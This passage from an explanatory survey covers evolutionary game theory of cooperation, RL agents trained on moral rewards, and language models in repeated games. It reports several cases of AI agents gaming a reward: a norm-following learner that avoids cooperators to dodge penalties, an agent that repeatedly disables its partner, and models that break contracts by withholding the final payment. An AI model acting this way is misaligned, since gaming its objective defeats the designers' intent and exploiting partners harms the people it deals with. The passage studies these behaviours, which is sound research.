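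Exceeding 4/9 lets defectors in, but it doesn't guarantee that they take over. As defectors spread, unconditional cooperators decline faster than tit for tat players, and the defectors may run out of victims. The replicator equation shows when this happens. It is a standard model of a very large population, in which the growth rate of each strategy's share equals its payoff minus the population's average. If c, t and d are the shares of unconditional cooperators, tit for tat players and defectors, the boundary between recovery and collapse is

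d + 2c = 16t.

Without unconditional cooperators, this gives the 1/17 threshold again. When defectors have only just arrived, the boundary is at c = 8/9. If unconditional cooperators make up 80% of the population at that moment, defectors grow to nearly four fifths of it before they decline, and unconditional cooperators end up below 1%. Almost everyone then plays tit for tat, and drift can begin again. If c is above 8/9, too few tit for tat players remain to restore cooperation.

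Mistakes make this worse, because selection then favours unconditional cooperators for a while. With a 1% chance of error on each move, a rare unconditional cooperator among tit for tat players expects about 29.6 points, while the tit for tat players expect about 29.0 because they retaliate against each other's mistakes. Without defectors, unconditional cooperators spread until they make up about 77% of the population. At this error rate, defectors can invade once that share reaches about 43%.

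### What researchers have proved about stability

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it can resist any rare newcomer. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) gives two conditions for this. First, no newcomer may earn more against residents than residents earn against each other. Second, if a newcomer earns exactly as much against residents, it must earn less against its own kind than residents earn against it. Tit for tat fails the second condition because tit for tat players and unconditional cooperators each earn 30 points against either type.

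Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that every other pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, also fails to be evolutionarily stable when nobody makes mistakes. When everyone plays the same pure strategy, only one sequence of moves ever occurs. A newcomer that would behave differently only after some other sequence earns the same as the residents, so selection can't remove it. Even constant defectors have this problem, because suspicious tit for tat behaves just as they do until someone cooperates.

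A population can resist every direct invasion and still be invaded indirectly, when a harmless new strategy spreads by drift and lets a harmful one invade. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) explain that when games are long enough, every equilibrium, cooperative or not, can be invaded this way, however much memory or intelligence the strategies have. Evolution should therefore produce cycles of cooperation and defection.

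They tested this prediction in simulations that put no limit on how complicated a strategy could become. Each strategy was a finite automaton, a set of internal states with a move for each state and rules for changing state after the opponent's move. A mutation could add or remove a state, or change a move or a rule. The population began with constant defectors. In each generation, strategies played in random pairs and left copies in proportion to their payoffs. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, with δ = 0.75.

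Cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. To find out why, García and van Veelen treated a strategy as established once it made up at least 90% of the population, and recorded whether the newcomers that replaced it had an advantage, a disadvantage or neither. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the replacements in populations larger than 500, and up to 100% in populations of about 1,000.

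*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable once players make errors. Stability guarantees only that newcomers can't spread while they are rare enough, so a large group arriving at once could still succeed.

Evolution can also act on what players try to achieve when they learn. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compared selfish learners with fairer learners, who try to raise the total payoff when the two players' payoffs are close and to narrow the gap when they are not. In a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs. When a selfish learner was paired with a fairer one, most pairs ended up cooperating. Selfish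 learning won when learning rules evolved as quickly as strategies, but fairer learners could invade when learning rules evolved more slowly, because the benefits of better cooperation had time to appear.

### Partial exploiters

In the examples so far, unconditional cooperators disappear or nearly disappear once exploiters arrive. But they can survive alongside exploiters who take only part of what they could. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, studied a pattern seen in about 10% of people who play public goods games, where each member of a group decides how much to give to a common project. These people match the others' average contribution until it reaches about half of what each could give. Above that, they give less as the others give more.

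Otsubo and colleagues simulated these partial exploiters together with unconditional cooperators, constant defectors and players who always match the others' average. The project's return rose steeply when average contributions passed one half, as in a hunt that succeeds only if enough people take part. In groups of 12, partial exploiters made up about 56% of the population and unconditional cooperators about 23%. Without partial exploiters, constant defectors took over in groups of nine or more.

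Suppose each member of a group of 12 starts with 1 unit, and a successful project pays everyone 4.8. If all 12 are partial exploiters who at first expect the others to give 56%, each settles on giving 44%, the project fails, and each has 0.56 left. If an unconditional cooperator takes the place of one of them, the others settle on giving about 48%, which brings the average to 52%, and the project succeeds. The cooperator ends up with 4.8 and the exploiters with about 5.3. The cooperator does worse than the exploiters in its group but far better than anyone did before it joined, so unconditional cooperators spread when they are rare. When they are common, most groups succeed without another one, and partial exploiters do better. The two types therefore settle into a stable mixture, which neither constant defectors nor players who match the average can invade.

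The result depends on the game. In groups of four, players who matched the others took over, but in groups of 16, constant defectors were the most common type. Partial exploiters can undermine cooperation instead of supporting it if they start holding back before contributions are high enough for the project to succeed. The result also doesn't carry over to the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a single unconditional cooperator can't rescue a shared project and a defector gains from exploiting that cooperator every time.

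### When to trust a simulated ranking

One way to check a result is to run the same program again with different random numbers, and to publish the code so that others can do so too. Knight and colleagues found that the program that came second in Axelrod's second tournament failed to reset a counter between matches. With the counter fixed, the program came twelfth. Nobody knows whether the fault affected the original result.

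The list of entrants also needs checking. Ten of the top 15 strategies in the error-free, fixed-length tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues came from a project that had trained them against strategies in the same library, including many of their opponents. Two others in the top 15 had access to the number of rounds and always defected in the last two. Entrants can also work together. In a 2004 tournament, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that recognised one another and sacrificed points to help a few of their own, and three of those took the top three places. A ranking is more convincing if it holds when the organiser removes each group of related entrants in turn.

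*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes that a simulation's strategies be unbiased and computationally equivalent. For example, a modeller who includes tit for tat could also include its opposite, which cooperates only after a defection and needs the same amount of memory.

Averages over a wide range of conditions can mislead. Glynatsi and Knight initially let the error rate vary from 0 to 100%, and tit for two tats had the third-best typical rank in tournaments with errors. But when more than half of moves go wrong, a strategy mostly does the opposite of what its designer intended. With error rates of at most 10%, tit for two tats dropped out of the top 15. Always defecting had the second-best typical rank when the continuation probability could be anything from 0 to 1, but dropped out of the top 15 when it was at least 0.9.

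An evolutionary simulation has to run long enough to show whether cooperation lasts after it appears. David Fogel's 1993 simulations produced cooperation from a population of defectors, but they ran for at most 1,000 generations, which García and van Veelen consider too short to tell. Kristian Lindgren's simulations ran for up to 90,000 generations and found cycles. Results also depend on how new strategies arise. Most models assume that a mutation is equally likely to produce any strategy. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) tried reasonable alternatives and found less cooperation.

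Finally, one can calculate the best reply to a strategy, and the answer doesn't depend on what other strategies entered the tournament. García and van Veelen give a procedure for any strategy that a finite automaton can represent. For each of the automaton's states, the procedure calculates the most an opponent could earn from then on, by comparing the opponent's two possible moves and the states they lead to. Against tit for tat at δ = 0.9, an opponent can earn at most 30 points when tit for tat is about to cooperate and 27 when it is about to defect. An unconditional cooperator has only one state, from which an opponent can earn 50 points, so it can be exploited even if it wins a tournament that no exploiter entered.

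## Agents that learn from moral rewards

A tournament strategy is fixed before play begins, but a learning agent must learn one from its reward, often while its partners are learning too. Whether others can exploit it therefore depends on the learning process as well as the moral rule in its reward.

Researchers have built many agents that learn from moral rewards, but they have seldom compared one moral theory with another. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed studies published up to the start of 2024 and found that researchers changed the agent's reward more often than any other component, and generally compared the resulting agent with one that had no ethics built in. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi are an exception, because they had agents with different moral rewards compete in the same games.

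### How Q-learning works

Their agents use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with an entry for each move in each situation. If it looks only at its partner's last move, there are four entries, for cooperating or defecting after the partner has cooperated or defected. Each entry estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it makes that move now and the best moves afterwards. After every round, the agent adjusts the entry for the move it has just made:

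new entry = old entry + η × (reward + δ × best entry in the new situation − old entry).

The learning rate η controls how far one round can shift an estimate. Suppose a selfish agent's entry for defecting after cooperation is 20. It defects, collects 5 points, and finds that the best entry in the new situation is 25. With δ = 0.9, the round's target value is 5 + 0.9 × 25 = 27.5. If η is 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way to that target, from 20 to 20.75.

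The agent usually makes the move with the highest entry, but it sometimes moves at random to find out what the other move is worth. If the partner is also learning, the value of a move can change during the match. Defecting may bring a high reward while the partner still cooperates, but a low one once the partner has learned to defect in return.

### Moral learners against a selfish one

In a 2023 study, Tennant and colleagues paired learners that had different rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. A selfish learner received the game's payoffs as its reward. The others received only a moral reward, so losing points in the game affected what they learned only if the moral reward took the loss into account.

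The utilitarian learner's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, that sum is 6 when both players cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 4 when both do. Cooperating therefore adds 1 to the reward whatever the partner does. The norm-following learner, called deontological, gets −5 if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round and 0 otherwise. Other learners were rewarded for kindness, equality, or an equal mixture of the two.

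In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish learner exploited the utilitarian, norm-following, kind and mixed learners in every run. The selfish and equality learners always ended up defecting against each other.

Most of this follows from which moves earn each learner the most reward against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The table uses the same payoffs and assumes a patient learner.

| Learner's reward | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat |
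|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Sum of payoffs | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Kindness | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Equality | cooperate | defect | match it, in cooperation or defection |
| Half equality, half kindness | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Conditional-cooperation norm | cooperate | either | lasting cooperation or lasting defection |

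The utilitarian, kind and mixed learners had learned exactly what their rewards favour, which left the selfish learner with no reason to stop defecting.

The selfish learner exploited its partners less often in the other two games, probably partly because of what it learns at the beginning, when its partner is still moving at random. With the payoffs used in the earlier sections, defecting against a random partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 3 points on average, while cooperating earns 1.5. In the Volunteer's Dilemma the difference is much smaller, with 2.5 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. In the Stag Hunt cooperating earns more, 2.5 against 2, and its advantage grows as the partner becomes more cooperative, so a learner that keeps exploiting its partner there has failed to learn which move earns more.

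### What the norm leaves undecided

The norm-following learner is the exception among these agents. Its reward gives it a reason to cooperate with cooperators but not with defectors, yet the selfish learner exploited it in every run.

Suppose the learner's four value estimates all start at zero. When it defects after its partner has cooperated, it loses 5 and the estimate for that move falls. Every other move earns 0 and leads to a situation in which the best estimate is also 0, so the other three estimates never change. The estimates for cooperating with a defector and for defecting in return therefore stay equal however long the learner trains, and its choice between them depends on how the program breaks ties. The table shows the long-run averages against a partner that always defects, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

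| How the program settles a tie | What the learner does after a defection | Learner's average | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first move listed, and lists cooperation first | cooperates | 0 | 5 |
| Chooses at random | cooperates half the time | 0.5 | 3 |
| Takes the first move listed, and lists defection first | defects | 1 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows use the same moral rule and learning method, but the learner in the top row always cooperates, while the one in the bottom row plays tit for tat after the first round. NumPy's argmax function, which many Python programs use to pick the highest entry, returns the first entry when several tie. If a program used it on a table of zeros with cooperation listed first, the agent would submit to exploitation in every run.

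Starting values can matter as much as the order of the list. Against a constant defector, if the entries start slightly above zero, the entry for the reply in use shrinks until the other overtakes it, so the learner keeps switching between the two. If the entries start slightly below zero, the entry for the reply in use rises towards zero, and once random moves stop, the learner sticks with whichever reply is ahead.

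The experiment shows that this agent can be exploited, but its norm doesn't cause it to submit. This could be checked by listing the two moves in the opposite order and running the experiment again. If the learner then retaliated, its earlier submission would have been due to the order of the moves in the code. Reversing the order wouldn't affect the utilitarian or the kind learner, because their rewards are strictly higher when they cooperate with a defector.

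A designer could remove the tie by also penalising cooperation with a defector, which turns permission to retaliate into a duty. Adding the agent's own payoff to the moral reward could also remove it. The next table gives the reward per round for each version, assuming the partner always makes the same move.

| | Norm alone | Norm plus a duty to retaliate | Norm plus own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
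| Cooperating with a cooperator | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Defecting against a cooperator | −5 | −5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Defecting against a defector | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both changes make the learner cooperate with a steady cooperator and defect against a steady defector. The version with its own payoff is more flexible, because it could learn to forgive a defection if forgiving restored a profitable relationship. But the penalty has to exceed the gain from defecting on a cooperator, which is 2 points here. If the temptation payoff rose from 5 to 9, defecting would earn 9 − 5 = 4 points after the penalty, compared with 3 for cooperating, and the agent would start exploiting cooperators.

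### When agents choose their partners

A player who can walk away from an exploiter has less need to retaliate. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which selfish learners chose whom to play with after seeing what others had recently done. Cooperation still emerged, because agents preferred cooperative partners and a defector risked being passed over.

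*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied populations that mixed agents with different rewards. Besides selfish, utilitarian, norm-following, equality and kind learners, there were four antisocial types whose rewards reversed the moral ones. For example, an aggressive learner earned a reward whenever it defected, and an anti-utilitarian learner tried to minimize the total payoff. Each population had 16 members, with eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. There were nine populations, so each type made up half of one of them.

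The researchers ran each population 20 times, for 30,000 episodes per run. In every episode, each agent saw everyone else's last move, chose a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. When deciding whether to cooperate, agents saw only their partner's last move, which the partner might have made against somebody else. Because there were too many possible situations to store in a table, each agent used one small neural network to estimate the value of each partner and another to estimate the value of each move.

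Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated most, in about 70% of moves by the end. The utilitarians took longer to learn to cooperate. The kind learners defected increasingly often for a period before their behavior stabilized. With a norm-following majority, cooperation levelled off at about 60%, although the norm-followers themselves learned to cooperate nearly all the time, and sooner than anyone else.

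Cooperation was missing because norm-followers mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, who defected against them repeatedly. Tennant and colleagues explain that an agent can't break a rule against defecting on cooperators if it never meets a cooperator. Norm-followers earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, yet they often scored very well on their own reward.

The incentive behind this behaviour is tiny. Agents made a random move 5% of the time, so even a fully trained norm-follower defected by accident in about 2.5% of its games. Each accident brought a penalty of 5 if the partner had just cooperated, an average of 0.125 a game, and no penalty if the partner had just defected. To avoid that average penalty, the agent chose a partner who left it with 0 game points when it could have had 3. The difference in penalties would have been larger early in training, when the agent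 had not yet learned to avoid them. If it never made a mistake, it would have no reason to prefer either kind of partner.

A reward made up only of penalties encourages an agent to avoid situations where the rule applies. The norm-follower's antisocial counterpart, which earned 5 for defecting against a cooperator instead of losing 5, sought out cooperators, which supports this explanation. Rewarding the norm-follower for cooperating with cooperators would give it a strong reason to look for them, worth nearly 5 a game. Of the two repairs in the table above, a duty to retaliate would leave the agent indifferent between partners, because it would lose 5 for a mistake with any of them. Adding its own payoff would make it prefer cooperators, with whom it earns 3 instead of 1.

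Agents in this population see a partner's last move but not the reason for it, so a duty to retaliate would also make an agent that had just punished a defector look like a defector to its next partner. Image scoring has the same problem.

The agents in the table of ties and those in the population both submit to defectors, even though neural networks hardly ever produce exact ties. This is probably because a network uses many of the same internal connections whether its opponent has cooperated or defected. A penalty for defecting after the opponent cooperates can therefore also lower the network's estimate of the value of defecting after the opponent defects. The agent could correct this error only by defecting against defectors and finding that it receives no penalty, but once it has learned to cooperate, it defects only in its rare random moves. Tennant and colleagues say that this norm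 gives the strongest signal for cooperation, but its reward gives no signal after a defection.

The results also suggest that partner choice restrains exploiters only when enough of their potential victims use it to avoid them. Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, but they didn't become unpopular. Some agents preferred defectors, and others chose selfish partners about as often as they chose anyone else.

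### The influence of an equality majority

Selfish learners became most cooperative in the population where equality learners were the majority. They cooperated in nearly 40% of their moves and kept this up for longer than in any other population. When utilitarian learners were the majority, selfish learners' cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training.

Tennant and colleagues note that the equality learners also cooperated about 40% of the time and infer that this drove the selfish learner to do the same, but that can't be the whole explanation. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so a partner who cooperates in a random 40% of rounds gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate. It would have a reason if its own record affected how the equality learners treated it. Equality learners do best by making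 the same move as their partner, and they can predict that move only from the partner's last one. If they learned to cooperate with recent cooperators and defect against recent defectors, they would behave much like tit for tat players, and a selfish agent would profit from having cooperated in its last game.

Despite this influence, the equality learners reached equal payoffs by defecting together about as often as by cooperating together, and their population cooperated less than those with a utilitarian, kind or norm-following majority. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiment, in which an equality learner and a selfish learner always ended in mutual defection. The later study had different payoffs, neural networks, several equality learners and a choice of partners, so it is unclear which of these led to the different result.

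### Which learning rules evolve

Designers could also test their choice of reward by making it compete with others. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) combined reinforcement learning with natural selection, so that agents evolved their own internal motives for cooperating instead of receiving them from a designer. McAvoy and colleagues found that fairer learners can displace selfish ones when learning rules evolve slowly. They also tested which parts of their successful rule were necessary.

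When play starts from mutual defection, payoffs are equal but low, so the fairer learner begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. It loses points at first, but this also lets it condition its cooperation on what the partner does. Once it finds a strategy to which cooperation is the best reply, a selfish partner learns to cooperate too.

McAvoy and colleagues then gave the learner simpler aims and paired it with a selfish partner.

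| What the learner tries to improve | Typical result with a selfish partner |
|---|---|
| Only the total payoff | the learner cooperates unconditionally and the partner defects |
| Only equality | payoffs are equal but low |
| Equality and its own payoff | much the same as two selfish learners |
| The total when payoffs are close, equality when they are not | mostly mutual cooperation |

The first two rows match what happened to the utilitarian and equality learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The last row may explain why the fixed mixture of kindness and equality failed. Its two parts always had the same weight, so it could not switch from putting cooperation first to putting fairness first once its partner took advantage of it.

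Whether fairer learning succeeds depends on how long players try a learning rule before judging it. Selfish learning won if they judged a rule after fewer than about 20 attempts to improve their strategies, because the fairer learner was still at a disadvantage from its early generosity. With slightly more attempts, whichever rule was already common could keep the other out. After about 60, the fairer rule won even when only one learner in a thousand began with it.

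Fairer learners don't have this advantage in every game. In Stag Hunts where one player cooperating alone can't raise the total payoff, even two fairer learners can get stuck in mutual defection, although they are less likely to end up there. Selfish learning can also survive in games where selfish pairs reach the highest total payoff but divide it unequally. Evolution in the model depends on average payoffs, so an unequal division doesn't disadvantage the learning rule that produced it.

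People seem to learn more like the fairer rule when the two aims conflict. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in which students played against extortionate and generous programs. In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31.3% of the time with the stronger version of each. By the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortionate one, even though full cooperation earned them the most against both.

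Evolution can also change how strongly learners respond to payoffs, whatever their goals. *Evolution of noisy learning in games (2025)* examines whether learners more sensitive to payoffs have an advantage, and finds that in some Stag Hunts the population splits into more and less sensitive types.

### Combining moral aims with self-interest

Agents with selfish rewards can still learn to behave generously. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes studies of the ultimatum game in which Q-learners became moderately generous without being rewarded for fairness. They were generally fairer when they gave weight to past experience and future rewards. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) adds fairness as a separate aim alongside the player's own payoff. As the pressure to be fair increased,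 the responder's strategy moved first one way and then the other, so giving a moral aim more weight may not keep moving behaviour in the same direction.

A practical weakness of many mixed rewards is that the agent has to know its partner's payoff, which a selfish partner has no reason to report honestly. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own reward and then apply what it learned to the behaviour it saw in others. In effect, the agent estimates what it would have gained in the other's place.

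The method was tested in three games with several agents. In one, somebody has to pull a costly lever so that others can leave a room. In another, agents have to clean a river, for no reward, so that apples will grow. In the third, they must leave some apples uneaten so that more will grow. Agents using the best version of the method earned more in total than ordinary selfish learners in all three games. In the lever and river games, they did as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards. When agents in the river game disliked inequality, those using estimates of others' rewards produced more than those with the true figures, and their worst-off agent got more than twice as much. But in the third game, agents with the true rewards achieved the highest total.

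Groups with high total rewards often divided the work unfairly, with one agent doing the unrewarded work and getting almost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave agents a running record of how everyone had done over many episodes, and made them value their own gains less when they had been ahead. In the lever game, the agents then took turns at the unrewarding job. This record extends to groups the idea of judging a pair's equality over a whole match. But agents' estimates of how others are doing work best when everyone wants the same things. If a partner values something the agent doesn't, the agent will misjudge how well the partner is doing.

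### Learning to retaliate

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* is the most direct recent test of what retaliation adds. The agent estimates its partner's prospects by applying its own value estimates with the roles reversed. It has a cooperative policy, which raises both its own prospects and its estimate of its partner's, and a defecting policy, which lowers that estimate. The researchers first had the agent use only the cooperative policy against a selfish learner trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and then let it switch temporarily to the defecting policy in response to misconduct.

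| Game | Cooperative policy only: agent's score / selfish learner's score | Total with switching | Total for two selfish learners | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.7 / 3.7 | 5.99 | 2 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9 / 3.8 | 7.98 | 4 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9 / 8.5 | 16.8 | 14 | 20 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other.

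The totals with switching are for an agent that learned both policies while playing. When the researchers trained the policies beforehand and then fixed them, the totals were about the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and rose to 19.3 in the Traveler's Dilemma. The selfish learner's reward function never changed. It learned to cooperate because its partner had made defection unprofitable, which the utilitarian learner in the 2023 study never did.

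The designers supplied the rule for switching, so the agent did not learn from a moral reward that it should retaliate. The method also relies on the partner's ability to learn. Against a partner that always defected, the agent would return to cooperation after each punishment, suffer a few more defections and punish again. The tests used only two-player games, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish.

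Retaliation was less useful in a small version of the river game. Two selfish learners earned a total of 14, while a selfish learner and the purely cooperative agent earned 18, and a selfish learner and the switching agent earned 16. These averages come from five runs that varied widely, so the ranking is uncertain. The switching agent tried to disable its partner with a beam about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative agents played each other. The selfish learner cleaned more of the river, but a disabled partner can't clean. The harder problem in this game was dividing the work.

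An agent that keeps punishing defectors can damage its own interests. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* with an agent that estimates how serious a defection was and adjusts how likely it is to punish. This avoided much of the punishment that hurt the agent and had no effect, and it produced more cooperation than earlier methods.

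## Language models in repeated games

The learners in the previous section had to discover cooperation by trial and error. A language model has already been trained to predict a vast amount of human writing, some of it about the Prisoner's Dilemma. It therefore has habits of play before anyone rewards it for playing, and training with a moral reward starts from those habits.

### Training a small model on moral rewards

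Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied their moral rewards to a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which is very small for a language model. The prompt described a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 without naming the game. It called the moves "action1" and "action2" and gave both players' moves from the previous round. The model trained against either tit for tat or a second model that was also learning.

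The model lost 3 points for breaking the norm against defecting on a cooperator. The table shows how much more reward the model got in a round from cooperating than from defecting, and what it learned against tit for tat.

| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | −1 | −1 | to defect |
| Norm | +3 | 0 | to cooperate, and almost never to defect against a cooperator |
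| Both players' points | +2 | +2 | to cooperate |
| Own points plus norm | +2 | −1 | to cooperate about half the time, but not to defect against a cooperator |

The last row tests one of the repairs suggested earlier for a norm that leaves open whether to retaliate, and the repair seems to have worked. Tit for tat itself would also cooperate half the time here, because each episode started from a randomly chosen previous round. Two tit for tat players would then cooperate throughout in a quarter of cases, defect throughout in another quarter, and take turns cooperating in the rest.

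The selfish version's defection against tit for tat is more puzzling. Tennant and colleagues describe it as an equilibrium strategy, but with these payoffs defection is the best reply only when δ is below one third. A patient player would cooperate and earn 3 points a round instead of 1. Training probably rewarded each move only for its immediate payoff, not for its effect on the partner's next move.

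The models then played four other games, with new labels for the moves and a partner that moved at random. The norm carried over well. In every game, the model trained on it almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and it mostly defected after a defection. Training did little to determine how the model responded to defection, because the reward was the same whether it then cooperated or defected, and a tit-for-tat partner rarely defects against a cooperative model.

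The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, whatever its partner had done. In one game, mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave each 4, so a utilitarian should have preferred to defect. The model had learned to cooperate, which maximises total points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than to maximise total points in each game.

Moral training could also undo selfish training. Some models were rewarded for their own points in the first half of training and given a moral reward in the second half. Afterward, they played much like models given the moral reward throughout.

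A model this small may have learned little more than which label to produce. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral ones appeared worse. When they replaced the payoffs with a story about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, the models' choices became more random, although they still leaned in the direction of their training. They also tried telling the untrained model to follow a moral principle, but it so rarely answered with a permitted move that they could not tell whether this had any effect. A larger model might learn something more general from the same rewards, or might already follow a moral principle when asked.

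The tests also say little about exploitation, because a partner that moves at random isn't trying to take advantage of anyone.

### Cooperation in the last round

Larger models play coherently without any such training, though not all in the same way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompts gave the number of rounds, usually ten, so a selfish player would have no reason to cooperate in the last one.

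| Model | Cooperation in the last round | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Cooperation after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then always defected. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

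Claude Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation rate may show only that the model kept playing something like tit for tat when it no longer had a selfish reason to. It cooperated at least 99% of the time in the first round, so its rate fell by over 40 percentage points during the game. It played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect. If about 60% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, a model that kept reciprocating at its usual rates would cooperate about 57% of the time in round ten.

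This habit loses the model few points. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a partner defects only in the last round, the partner gains 2 points and the model loses 3 of the 30 it would otherwise have earned.

Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, was the easiest to exploit. It cooperated 14.3% of the time after a partner cooperated and 22.2% after a partner defected. If it played the Prisoner's Dilemma at those rates, a partner that always defected would average about 1.9 points a round against it, while one that always cooperated would average only 0.4.

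A model's successor can play quite differently. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The figures for individual frontier models are rough because each model played only once against each fixed strategy in each game.

### Keeping a contract until the last payment

A model that reciprocates against exploiters can still exploit others. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers or suppliers in a simulated catering business. Over 11 weeks, the customer made payments and the supplier bought ingredients and delivered meals. No outside authority enforced the contract. The study paired each model with programs that either broke the contract at once or kept it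 for as long as the model did.

When the other side broke the contract first, the models broke it in return in 89.5 to 100% of games, but some were slow to react. As a supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing to a customer who never paid, whereas Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 units of profit before it stopped delivering.

Against cooperative partners, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played as a customer. It typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods, which raised its payoff by about 6% compared with a program that kept its contracts. At that point the supplier has nothing left to withhold, and Gemini 3 Pro took the same opportunity in round ten. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' defections as deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers'. Suppliers faced changing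 prices and spoiled ingredients, though the models defected about as often when the contracts were easy to fulfil.

The prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff, so these results show how they pursue that goal, not necessarily how they would act if left to choose. When Sajja and colleagues either added an instruction not to defect first or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, defection fell to between 2.8 and 13.1%. With both additions together, however, the models' payoffs as suppliers fell well below those of the program that kept its contracts but stopped dealing with anyone who broke them.

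### When play repeats

Repetition gives selfish players a reason to cooperate, but it can have the opposite effect on language models. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three stages in the training of seven families of small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The base model is trained only to predict text. The second-stage model is also trained on examples of good answers, and the third on people's preferences or other rewards. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two or the last forty rounds.

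In a single round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, third-stage models volunteered 2.7 percentage points more often than second-stage models. In repeated play, they volunteered 7.3 points less often. In all seven model families, the third stage's volunteering rate relative to the second's was lower in repeated play than in a single round. The third stage also lost its lead in a public goods game and in a game about sharing a common resource. A developer who tested only single decisions could conclude that the last stage of training had made a model more cooperative, even if it had made the model less cooperative in repeated play.

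Showing the models forty past rounds instead of two, which kept old defections in view for longer, lowered average cooperation by about 1 point in the base models, 8 in the second stage and 11 in the third. None of these games included a deliberate exploiter. Liu and colleagues suggest that each model stops cooperating after its partner defects, which gives the partner a reason to stop too, much as two tit for tat players can keep retaliating against each other after one mistake.

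The models also seemed to react to earlier rounds even when doing so could not affect later ones. In a public goods game described as the final round, keeping one's money always pays more than contributing it, whatever others did earlier. Seeing a record of earlier rounds still lowered contributions by 12 to 16 points on average, though the effect varied a lot between model families. Average contributions in this game were also about the same when the prompt announced the last round as when it gave a 99% chance of another. A model that retaliates for a partner's past actions without regard to the future can still deter exploiters, but it may keep retaliating when retaliation no longer has any use.

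### When cooperation is the moral choice

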